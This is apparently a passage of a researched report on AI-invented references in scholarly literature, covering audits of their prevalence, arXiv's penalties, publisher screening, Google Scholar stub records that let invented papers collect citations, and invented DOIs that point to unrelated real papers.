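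3. They looked for these on Google Scholar. A reference counted as real if Google Scholar had the work itself, a stub record with at least three citations, or at least three records containing the exact title.

The third step accepts an invented reference once enough papers have copied it, so the audit misses some of the most entrenched ones.

Because the indexes are incomplete, and were before ChatGPT came out too, Zhao and colleagues took the unmatched share in November 2022 as a baseline and counted only the increase since then. For each month t, they estimated the number of non-existent references as

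N_t = R_t × ε_t

where R_t is the number of references in that month's papers and ε_t is the increase in the unmatched share since November 2022, adjusted for changes in which journals people cite. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 0.27% | 8,140 |

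The 2025 total of 146,932 non-existent references includes a projection for September to December from an exponential curve. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PMC. The researchers must have scaled up the PMC count from their 10% sample, which averages about 280,000 references a month and at a rate of 0.27% would contain fewer than 800 non-existent ones. SSRN's high rate of 1.91% is less certain. Its 767 non-existent references imply a total of only about 40,000 references that month, a tenth of SSRN's monthly average, so the papers may have been unusual.

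The arXiv preprints in the audit have about 30 references each. At a rate of 0.39%, that is 30 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.12 non-existent references per preprint, or one for every eight or nine preprints. The share of preprints affected is smaller, because some contain several. The rise is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. Over the whole period, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.1 points.

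To test the method, eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The proportion of these that did not exist was close to the estimates. Language models are the most likely cause of the increase, since the rate is also higher in the arXiv subfields where a text detector finds more AI-written abstracts (r = 0.44).

### Why an audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer

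Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported much smaller numbers in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they collected 126 million references from PMC papers and could check 97.1 million of them. They looked up the identifier attached to each one and compared the title on record with the title in the paper. If the titles differed and there was no innocent explanation, such as an abbreviation, they searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted the reference as fabricated if none of the four had it.

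Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate was about four per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in those seven weeks, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

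Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PMC in a single month is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

| | *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, PMC only | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 374,807, a 10% sample | About 2.5 million |
| Period | 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References it could check | Those with a title | Those with an identifier that led to a record |
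| What it counted | The rise in unmatched titles since November 2022 | Individual references with a title in none of four databases |
| Result | About 8,140 in August 2025 | 4,046 in the whole period |

The different periods explain part of the gap. Topaz and colleagues' total includes 2023 and early 2024, when these references were still rare. Their rate for the end of 2025 works out at about 340 a month, which is three times their average for the whole period but still only one twenty-fourth of 8,140.

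Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the identifiers the audit used. Tay says that Topaz and colleagues relied on PMIDs, the numbers PubMed gives to the articles it lists. Few journals ask authors for PMIDs. As a commenter on Retraction Watch pointed out, publishers or PMC usually add them later by matching each reference to a known article. A reference to a nonexistent work should match nothing and get no PMID, which would put it among the 29 million references the audit left out. The audit could catch it only if the matching wrongly gave it a real article's PMID.

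If all the non-existent references estimated for PMC in August 2025 were among the 23% of references without a usable identifier, about 1.2% of that group (0.27% / 0.23) would be non-existent. That rate is plausible, but nobody has checked the group separately.

The two teams also counted different things. Topaz and colleagues judged each reference individually and discarded the doubtful ones. Zhao and colleagues counted any increase in unmatched titles, some of which could be real papers whose titles a chatbot had reworded or that were too new to be indexed. Zhao's estimate may therefore be somewhat high, but the *Lancet* figure is almost certainly far too low as a total for PMC.

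The *Lancet* figure of 4,046 also probably includes some real works. In the team's own test on 500 records, 91% of the references that the system called fabricated were fabricated, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too few details about its AI-assisted method. Language models may also not have invented all of the fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues also suspect paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. They found two authors who shared 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

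### Audits that people checked by hand

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an audit by *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software checked more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025 and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s journalists then checked the top 100 and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist.

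That is about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the rate Topaz and colleagues found for the same year, even though the journalists checked only 100 publications. The sample covers every subject, so it does not test the biomedical figure directly, but it is consistent with the *Lancet* audit having missed most cases. If the same share held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain a non-existent reference.

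In computer science, Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people spent about a month checking. They confirmed that 739 were invalid, in 604 papers (1.07% of the papers checked). Roughly 600 of the invalid references were untraceable, and the rest cited real works with wrong details.

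The yearly share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The earlier average is more than half of the 2025 rate, and people produced some of those earlier invalid references without chatbots. An analysis that Naddaf and Quill cite found a much sharper rise at three other computer science conferences, where the share of papers with a potentially invented reference grew from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

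False alarms are common in all of this work. In 22 of the 100 publications that *Nature* checked, the suspicious references were genuine, and in 13 more it was unclear whether they were. Of the references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, 71% were valid.

The worst case is an error that İlter (2026) found in his own work and described in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* He had originally reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models were "phantoms". When he rechecked the 939 references behind that figure, none was fabricated. His software had often copied extra text after the end of a DOI, so valid DOIs failed to resolve. It had also extracted no references from 16 of the papers.

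İlter then read the references from the files authors use to typeset their papers, instead of from PDFs, and searched by hand for any that had no match. He found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. His first attempt had raised 939 false alarms and missed most of the 13, because nine of them were in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

His new rate is lower than Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv, but 11 of the 13 references came from two papers, and one more such paper would have raised the rate considerably. The 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% also looks too narrow, because it appears to treat references from the same paper as independent.

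İlter's mistake would matter less in an audit that subtracts a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues do when they compare 2025 with 2022. If software misreads the same share of references every year, the subtraction removes that error, which would remain in a single count.

### How many get past moderators and reviewers

arXiv does not review papers, but volunteer moderators reject submissions that look unsuitable, with the help of screening software. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the researchers obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were non-existent, several times the share in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of all non-existent references passed moderation, because moderators accepted most of the manuscripts that contained them.

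According to Zhao and colleagues, moderators may start from a suspicious title or abstract and do not normally evaluate the whole reference list. Software flags some submissions with unusual bibliographies. So moderation stops about a fifth of non-existent references, mostly as a side effect of rejecting manuscripts that have other problems.

Journals remove even fewer non-existent references from the papers they accept. Zhao and colleagues found 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of these had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, and the researchers could compare 2,241 of them with the published version in PMC. An estimated 85.3% of the non-existent references were still in the published versions.

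The 85.3% figure measures only how often authors, reviewers and editors correct a reference list. Rejecting a manuscript also keeps its references from being published, at least until the authors submit it elsewhere, but the figure excludes rejected manuscripts.

Among biomedical journals, how often a journal is cited was clearly related to its rate of non-existent references only at the extremes. The rate was markedly lower in the most cited tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least cited tenth. Between these groups, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

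In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Reviewers usually focus on the methods and results, and checking 30 to 50 references for every paper would take a long time. Authors are often no more careful. Of 94 respondents, 39 admitted to pasting in formatted references without checking them.

Publishers rarely act on non-existent references after a paper is published. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers Topaz and colleagues identified, and had acted on only about 45. Many of the papers were less than a year old, and their publishers may not have known about the problem. The figure shows that hardly anyone finds these references after publication, not that publishers refuse to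 act on reported ones.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. 404 Media quoted him as saying that they would be banned for a year, and that arXiv would then accept their papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. The penalty applies only where there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks. Tay notes that Dietterich announced it on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

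Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a slightly milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year is up. Only some of them must then submit peer-reviewed work, and three such papers are usually enough to lift the restriction. arXiv holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be named on the paper.

The main difficulty with arXiv's ban is enforcement, as the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* indicates. arXiv has to find an invented reference before it can punish anyone, and it relies on a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. Nearly 300 volunteers moderate about 1,000 manuscripts a day, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which was summarising a report in *Nature*. At 30 references per manuscript, that is 30,000 references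 a day, of which roughly 120 would be non-existent at the rate of August 2025. Dietterich said that arXiv was testing moderation tools that use language models, but that the tools were still far from ready.

arXiv did ban a number of authors in May for invented references. It is harder to tell whether the ban has deterred others. Authors posted about 40,000 preprints in September, compared with around 30,000 a month from March to July. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up.

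On October 1 arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, but it still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One physicist pointed out that co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns submitting.

These numbers show that the ban has not reduced submissions, but they don't measure the accuracy of the papers' references. Authors worried about the ban might submit just as often and check their references more carefully. The large audits all end before May 2026, so they can't show whether this has happened. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' measurement on preprints from before and after the announcement would be a good test.

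### Screening by publishers

Some journals now check for non-existent references before sending a paper to reviewers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks those by hand. The journal does not accept resubmissions of manuscripts that contained an invented reference.

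Larger publishers rely more on automated checks. Frontiers flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some turn out to be harmless. IOP Publishing runs Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns. For ICLR 2026, an AI conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, from about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The organisers rejected all manuscripts in which they confirmed an invented reference, but would not say how many there were.

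The best evidence that screening helps comes from Grounded AI, whose chief executive, Joe Shockman, said its software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work. Naddaf and Quill infer that publishers catch a large share of them before publication.

The tenfold difference and the 85.3% survival rate of non-existent references from preprint to journal could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Journals reject many weak manuscripts for other reasons, which also removes the invented references in them, while accepted papers keep most of theirs. Grounded AI's comparison also has weaknesses. It does not follow the same manuscripts from submission to publication, it counts flags instead of confirmed cases, and the company sells the software. Publishers could settle this by reporting how many invented references they confirmed in submissions and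 what happened to each manuscript.

Rejection may also just send papers with non-existent references elsewhere. According to 澎湃新闻, Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI peer review, told *Nature* that papers turned away by arXiv will end up on other platforms. None of the publishers in Naddaf and Quill's article described a way to warn other journals about a rejected manuscript.

Authors can avoid many invented references by using a search tool that retrieves papers from an index, instead of asking a chatbot to recall them. Ordinary code in such a tool can check that the model cites only retrieved papers. Tay tested 100 references from two of these tools, Consensus and Undermind. A checking service flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty details. The test was small and informal, and Tay points out that the safeguard fails if the index contains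 records of works that do not exist.

### Correction or retraction

Publishers disagree about what to do when an invented reference has already been published. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter, former medical journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue that the journal should retract the paper. They expect retractions to make other authors check their references. Topaz prefers a correction when the reference is incidental to the findings. He told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, many of them probably honest mistakes.

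Retraction makes more sense for a paper like one on urinary surgery. CIDRAP reports that 18 of the 30 references Topaz and colleagues could check in that paper were fabricated. Publishers have retracted some works of this kind, including a machine-learning book, mentioned by Tay, that Springer Nature withdrew because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Review articles deserve particular attention because researchers and the doctors who write treatment guidelines rely on them, and because the *Lancet* audit found a 57% higher rate of fabrication in reviews than in other papers.

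Corrections usually depend on somebody noticing the error. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference gave the wrong journal and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. He reported it in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and the journal corrected the reference in March. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference had come from ChatGPT. Cabanac could catch it because it carried his name and Google Scholar had linked it to his profile, but nobody receives an alert when an invented reference names authors who do not exist.

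## How does a paper that was never written collect citations?

Once a non-existent paper has been cited in print, an index may give it its own entry, with a citation count like a real paper's. The best-documented case is an article attributed to Ben Williamson that he never wrote. A follow-up study examined 137 papers that cited it. Most of the references to it differed in the details, so language models probably re-invented the article more often than authors copied it from one another.

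### What an index does with a reference it cannot match

A citation index collects papers, extracts their references, matches each one to a work in the collection and counts the matches. According to Tay, matching is the hardest step, because authors shorten names to initials, transliterate them differently, abbreviate journal titles inconsistently and make typing errors. Strict matching misses some citations of real papers, while loose matching can count a reference to a non-existent paper as a citation of a real one with a similar title, without creating a new entry. This is probably why Google Scholar alerted Cabanac to the invented reference in a dental journal.

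Indexes differ most in what they do when nothing matches:

| Index | What happens to an unmatched reference |
|---|---|
| Google Scholar | It may become a stub record with its own citation count, which appears among ordinary search results |
| Web of Science | Users can look it up through a separate feature called Cited Reference Search |
| Scopus | Users can look it up among "secondary documents" |
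| OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar | It appears to get no entry, because they seem to display only references they can match |

Google Scholar assembles a stub record from other papers' citations of the work, so the details are often incomplete or wrong. The record has no abstract and usually no link to a text. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates a stub record only after several indexed works have cited the same reference, but this is a guess, because the software's rules are not public. Tay's own blog posts have legitimate stub records, because scholarly papers have cited them and Google Scholar doesn't index blogs as scholarship.

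The stricter design of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar may also exclude real books that exist only in print. But it matters for newer search tools such as Undermind and Consensus, which follow citations from one paper to the next. If their data contained stub records, these tools could follow citations from real papers to one that nobody wrote.

For *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues examined more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related subjects and found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. They were most surprised that such a reference can become searchable once other publications have repeated it. A researcher who looks up the title on Google Scholar then finds what seems to be confirmation, although all of it comes from papers that made the same mistake.

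### From a reference list to a library catalogue

Libraries can make a non-existent reference look even more official. Many use a *link resolver*, software that takes a reader from a reference to whatever copy the library can provide. A journal or e-book website shows a link beside each reference, and the link passes the reference's details to the library's system, which builds a page from them.

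Tay warns that even when a reference does not exist, that page looks like a real catalogue record, and the reader can ask the library to obtain the work from elsewhere. The software looks for a copy of the work without checking that the work exists. The librarian who tries to fill the request may be the first person to discover the mistake.

The link resolver can take the details directly from the citing paper, without a stub record. Stub records spread in similar ways. Tay mentions that Google Scholar's data can reappear in library search systems, reference managers and academic social networks. A reader who saves a stub record to a reference manager may end up with an ordinary-looking entry, with no reminder that Google Scholar never found the paper.

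A link can also expose an invented reference if no stub record exists yet. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial with many references linked to Google Scholar. Several links led to an article-not-found page, including those for non-existent papers attributed to two real researchers, Skrentny and Cantwell. Other links led to articles by different authors. If a few more papers had already cited the same invented papers, some of the dead links might have led to stub records instead.

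### The article Williamson never wrote

Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, explains how he discovered the article. He studies education and technology and edits an academic journal. In December 2025 an author submitted a manuscript to the journal that cited a paper by Williamson called "Education governance and datafication". He had never written it. He searched for the title on Google and found a second version with a co-author and a different journal:

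| | In the manuscript | Found on Google |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Williamson | Williamson and Piattoeva |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | *European Educational Research Journal* | *Education and Information Technologies* |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

Both versions are plausible. Williamson has published in the first journal, and he writes about education, governance and datafication. He has also written with Nelli Piattoeva, though never for the second journal. Tay found that the two had published on related topics in 2019 and in a book chapter in 2020. An editor handling a paper that cited either version would have had little reason to doubt the reference.

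Williamson then turned to Google Scholar, which had a stub record for the article. The record had 43 citations when Tay examined it, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Tay suggests that people may have introduced the error.

The early dates are weak evidence that anyone cited this article before chatbots existed, as Tay partly acknowledges, because the citing papers come from very poor sources and their dates may be wrong. A paper that really appeared in 2019 could hardly have cited an article from 2021 or 2022, the years in the two versions Williamson found. It may instead have contained a garbled citation of a real work by Williamson and Piattoeva, and Google Scholar may then have attached that citation to the stub record.

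### Did the citing papers copy it or invent it again?

In 2003, long before language models, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in references to real papers to detect copying. Two people who each mistype a page number will rarely make the same mistake, so when many papers contain an identical misprint, nearly all of them must have copied it. If 100 misprinted references contained 20 different misprints, about 80 of the references would be copies.

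Simkin and Roychowdhury modeled how misprinted citations spread and estimated that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it, according to Tay. The rest probably copied the reference from another paper's bibliography. People who cite this way can spread a non-existent reference as easily as a misprinted one, since they never try to open the work.

Nobody can have read "Education governance and datafication", so every reference to it is a mistake, and the same reasoning ought to separate the copies from the independent inventions. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026) makes this comparison possible. The study collected 137 accessible papers through Google Scholar and ordinary Google searches. (This is not evidence that the number of citations tripled after Tay counted 43, because Tay's figure comes from Google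 Scholar alone.)

The references in these papers recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and duplication occurred in nearly 30% of cases. If a case is one citing paper, about 97 of the 137 references were not duplicates. Authors who copied the reference from each other's bibliographies would mostly have ended up with the same journal, year and page numbers. The variety is much easier to explain if models produced the title many times with different details each time.

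The title is short and predictable enough for a model to invent it more than once. It consists of three of Williamson's research topics joined by "and", so it resembles an invented package name more than a typical invented reference. A model has many more choices for the journal, year, volume and pages, and the versions differ in those details.

However, the 30% is only a rough guide to the amount of copying, because two models can produce the same reference independently. The study also examined ten AI-written essays on datafication and school governance. Of their references, 9.2% did not exist, and one of these exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson article. Simkin and Roychowdhury could ignore such coincidences because human typing errors, unlike a model's errors, are close to random.

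Even the matching essay is ambiguous. If the AI could search the web while it wrote, it may have copied the reference from one of the citing papers. It could also have invented the reference, since the study concludes that web access does not fully prevent this.

Copying can also produce references that do not match each other, because an author, or a model with web search, may take the title from one citing paper and then supply a journal and page numbers that seem to fit. Researchers could sometimes tell whether a reference was copied by comparing the other references in the citing papers. Two papers probably got the reference separately if it is the only one they share, but probably not if they share a whole run of references in the same order.

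In the study, a version of ChatGPT was also asked how it generates citations. With web search turned off, it described the Williamson article as genuine and said it had reconstructed references from learned patterns. This explanation is probably right, but the model's own account is weak evidence for it, because the model generates such accounts the same way it generates references. The recombined details in the 137 papers are better evidence.

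### An older non-existent paper with nearly 400 citations

Identical references can also come from a shared source that none of the authors recognised as one. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) traced one such case, which had nothing to do with language models. Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, noticed a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article" in a journal's instructions for authors. Van der Geer and two co-authors had supposedly published this paper in 2000, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*.

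He knew a psychologist called Van de Geer and tried to find the paper. The closest match to the journal's name was an Italian journal that had started only in 2002. Volume 163 would also have been unusually high for any journal in the field, where a volume usually covers a year. The publisher, Elsevier, had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs.

In October 2017 Web of Science listed 398 references to the Van der Geer paper. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, and almost two-thirds of those papers were in Procedia, an Elsevier series of conference proceedings for which the organisers select the papers. Harzing checked how the most cited of these papers used the reference and noticed that it was often first or last in the list. She then came across the same reference in a conference's submission template, a sample document in which authors were supposed to replace every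 part with their own text.

So hundreds of authors had probably started from the same template and forgotten to delete the example. Procedia had published nearly 85,000 papers since 2009, enough for the total to reach the hundreds even though fewer than one in 200 contained the mistake.

The template doesn't explain all of the citations. Harzing and Kroonenberg could open 12 of the 20 most cited papers that Web of Science listed as citing the Van der Geer paper. Eight cited it in support of an unrelated statement, on subjects that included semiconductors and blood pressure. Three had it in the reference list but never referred to it in the text. The last didn't contain the reference at all, so the index had apparently made an error.

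In an update, *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) found that the total had passed 500. Of 19 journal articles that had cited the reference since the start of 2018, she could read 11, and eight of these used it to support a statement. In six of the eight, it was number 1 in the reference list. Harzing suspects a fault in typesetting software, combined with numbered references, which make errors hard to see. A simpler possibility is that some authors left the example at the top of an automatically numbered list and typed the citation numbers in the text by hand, so that "[1]" pointed to the wrong paper.

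Simkin and Roychowdhury's reasoning would correctly classify these references as copies, but the citing authors copied them from a template, not from each other's papers. A language model can act as a similar common source. Correcting one citing paper would not have stopped the next author from using the template, and it does not stop a model from generating the citation to the Williamson article again.

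Citations of the reference fell when Elsevier stopped accepting new proposals for the two most affected Procedia series in February 2017. Seventy-four papers cited it in 2016, and 19 did in the first ten months of 2017. Journal articles continued to cite it at about the same rate.

### How copying and re-invention add up

A little arithmetic helps to compare the effects of copying and re-invention. Suppose that each paper containing a non-existent reference leads, on average, to R later papers that copy it. One invention then produces the first paper, R copies of it, R² copies of those copies, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is

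1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each paper that cites an invented reference leads to an average of R = 0.5 more papers that copy it, the reference appears in two papers on average, including the first, before the copying stops. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and copying alone can keep the reference in circulation indefinitely.

Now suppose that models also re-invent the reference s times a year, and that each time an author publishes it. Every re-invention starts its own chain of copies, so in the long run the number of new citing papers per year is

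s / (1 − R)

Here are the results for ten re-inventions a year:

| R | Citing papers from one invention | New citing papers a year with ten re-inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

In this model, R is also the share of all citing papers that are copies. When R is 0.8, for example, each invention leads to five papers, four of them copies. Simkin and Roychowdhury attributed a similar share of citations, about 80%, to copying, although they were studying real papers.

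If every duplicate of the Williamson article were a copy and every other version a separate invention, R would be about 0.3. About 96 inventions would then account for the 137 papers, since 96 / 0.7 ≈ 137. For one invention to lead to an average of 137 papers by copying alone, R would have to be about 0.993 (1 − 1/137). A single chain could grow that large by chance with a lower R, but then most of the references should have been identical.

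These figures are only illustrative. Many of the citing papers are recent, and papers that copy the reference from them may not have been published yet, so the eventual R may be higher. R can also change. A stub record should raise it by making the reference easier to find and more convincing, while a public warning should lower it. No study has directly measured R for a non-existent reference.

The model shows what different remedies could achieve. With ten re-inventions a year, preventing all copying would reduce the number of citing papers from 14 a year to 10 if R = 0.3, and from 50 to 10 if R = 0.8. Halving the number of re-inventions would halve the total at any value of R. More accurate citations from chatbots would therefore probably help more than deleting the stub record for the Williamson article, but deleting the record could help more for a reference that spreads mainly through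 bibliographies.

### Stub records have become more common

The Williamson article has unusually many citations, but the number of references like it is growing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the audit of 111 million references, also measured the share of cited works that could not be linked to any real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers. This share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections the audit covers.

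Some of these works are presumably real but missing from the web, as with any stub record. Such works are unlikely to explain the increase, because authors had no obvious reason to start citing many more obscure works in 2024. The increase coincides with a general rise in non-existent references, and more invented references would produce more stub records even if authors copied references no more often than before.

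The researchers searched Google Scholar after the papers had come out, so an entry they found may have been created after the paper that cites it. The result shows that non-existent references are accumulating in the index, but not that authors copied them from there.

Zhao and colleagues worry that this accumulation will eventually affect the models too, since companies train models on many of the same open-access papers. A model could then learn an invented reference from those papers and reproduce it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models are more likely to reproduce a text the more often it appears in their training data.

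Tay thinks this is unlikely for now because each invented reference is a tiny part of the training text, but knows of no study that has tested it.

The Van der Geer reference would be a good test of whether models learn non-existent references from the literature. People had cited it more than 500 times by 2019, before chatbots could have invented it, and it also appears in many templates. If models produce it more often than other non-existent references of the same kind, they must have learned it from the literature. The Williamson article is harder to test, because a model can generate the title even if it wasn't in its training data.

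### Who can correct or remove a stub record?

Google controls the stub record, and the journals that published the citing papers control the references it is based on. Neither is likely to remove an established record or reference quickly.

A journal can correct its own paper, as the dental journal did for Cabanac. If it replaces the text online and Google Scholar processes the new version, the stub record should lose one citation. But the Williamson article had 43 citations in Google Scholar, so many editors would each have to make a correction. Tay describes the sources he examined as very poor, and journals that did not check the reference before publication have little incentive to correct it afterwards.

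Some editors do more than the minimum. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah S. Richardson, a professor, about an invented citation involving her work. She was surprised to hear from the journal. Such an email lets the supposed author warn others, but it doesn't change any index.

Google could delete the record or label it more clearly, but its response to deliberate fraud suggests that it may not give priority to honest mistakes. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers invented an author and bought citations for that person, which Google Scholar counted. They also looked through more than 1.6 million profiles and identified cases in which real authors seemed to have inflated their counts. Reese Richardson (2025) complains that Google Scholar still appears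 to have done nothing about such manipulation, 15 years after a fictitious researcher called Ike Antkare became one of the most cited scientists in its listings.

Tay suggests that Google Scholar add warnings to stub records or show where their details came from. Readers can already exclude these records from their search results, but they have to know what the [CITATION] label means, and excluding them also hides real works that are not online.

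Publicity can partly make up for the lack of a removal process. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that Williamson wrote about his non-existent article and discussed it with *The Observer*, a British newspaper. Anyone who searches for the title online may now find a warning as well as the papers that cite it. But this requires a real person to notice the reference and have the time and standing to publicise it, and Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in invented references are less likely than usual to match any real researcher's profile.

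## What happens to an invented DOI?

A stranger can register an invented package name, but not an invented DOI. An invented DOI may still lead to a paper, because a model sometimes writes one that is already in use. When researchers checked the DOIs on references that GPT-4o had invented, almost two-thirds led to real papers on unrelated subjects. A database can then count the invented reference as a citation of one of those papers.

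### Who can make a DOI work

Publishers register DOIs through twelve agencies. Entering a prefix alone after `https://doi.org/` shows which agency it belongs to, according to Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025). In December 2025 the highest prefixes were in the 10.80000s, so `10.100000` led to an error page, although an agency may assign it one day.

Models can easily imitate an existing prefix. Naddaf and Quill reproduce an AI-written reference to a non-existent 2022 article in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Its DOI, `10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012`, begins like the journal's real ones but leads to no publication. Only the organisation that holds the prefix 10.1146 could register it, and that organisation has no reason to do so for an article it never published. An attacker who joined Crossref would get a different prefix, and Crossref would first check which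 journals or books the DOIs were for.

Outsiders can still imitate a working DOI. Some organisations hand out DOI-like strings that work only on their own websites, whose addresses may differ from doi.org by a single letter. A website owner can also display a plausible DOI that links straight to another page. Pasting the string into a browser after the real `https://doi.org/` exposes both tricks. Crossref admits a publisher that uses such strings only after the publisher has removed them from its website and articles. Crossref does not connect these strings with language models.

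A stranger can occasionally take over the destination of a real DOI, but an invented DOI that nobody has registered has no destination to take over. Crossref mentions registered DOIs that now lead to unexpected content such as a gambling site, presumably because the publisher gave up its web address and somebody else bought it.

### Where invented DOIs lead

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest measurement in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 35 of the 176 references and gave DOIs for 33 of those. Twenty-one of the DOIs (64%) led to unrelated articles, and 12 (36%) did not work. With so few DOIs, the true share leading to unrelated articles could plausibly be from 47% to 78%.

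A random string would almost never match a registered DOI, so GPT-4o must often have reproduced a real DOI with the wrong title, or invented one in a series where many numbers are already registered. The DOI of Linardon and colleagues' article, `10.2196/80371`, ends in a five-digit number, so changing one digit could well produce the DOI of another article from the same publisher. The invented *Annual Review* DOI ends in two six-digit numbers, and a made-up pair will hardly ever match a real one.

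Other invented identifiers are even more likely to match a real record by accident. PubMed numbers its articles more or less consecutively, so most plausible numbers belong to an article. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, and the PubMed numbers belonged to unrelated papers. When the researchers asked again, ChatGPT gave the same titles with different years and different wrong numbers.

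This also happens in published papers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified the 100 invented references that GPTZero had found in papers from NeurIPS 2025. One of them carried the arXiv number 2107.13586, which belongs to a real paper with a different title and authors. Ansari calls this "identifier hijacking" and lists it as the main fault in four references and a secondary fault in 29, so about a third had a working identifier for some other work. The share is lower than in Linardon and colleagues' study, perhaps because the 100 include references with no identifier.

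Ansari argues that a working link misleads reviewers, who click on it, see a real paper and assume the reference is correct. Ansari did not test this on reviewers, but it is plausible. If it is true, a DOI that leads to the wrong paper is more harmful than one that leads nowhere.

Models also give wrong DOIs for real papers. In Linardon and colleagues' test, this happened in 51 of 135 cases (38%). The rate was 18% in the general review of depression and 74% in the general review of body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less.

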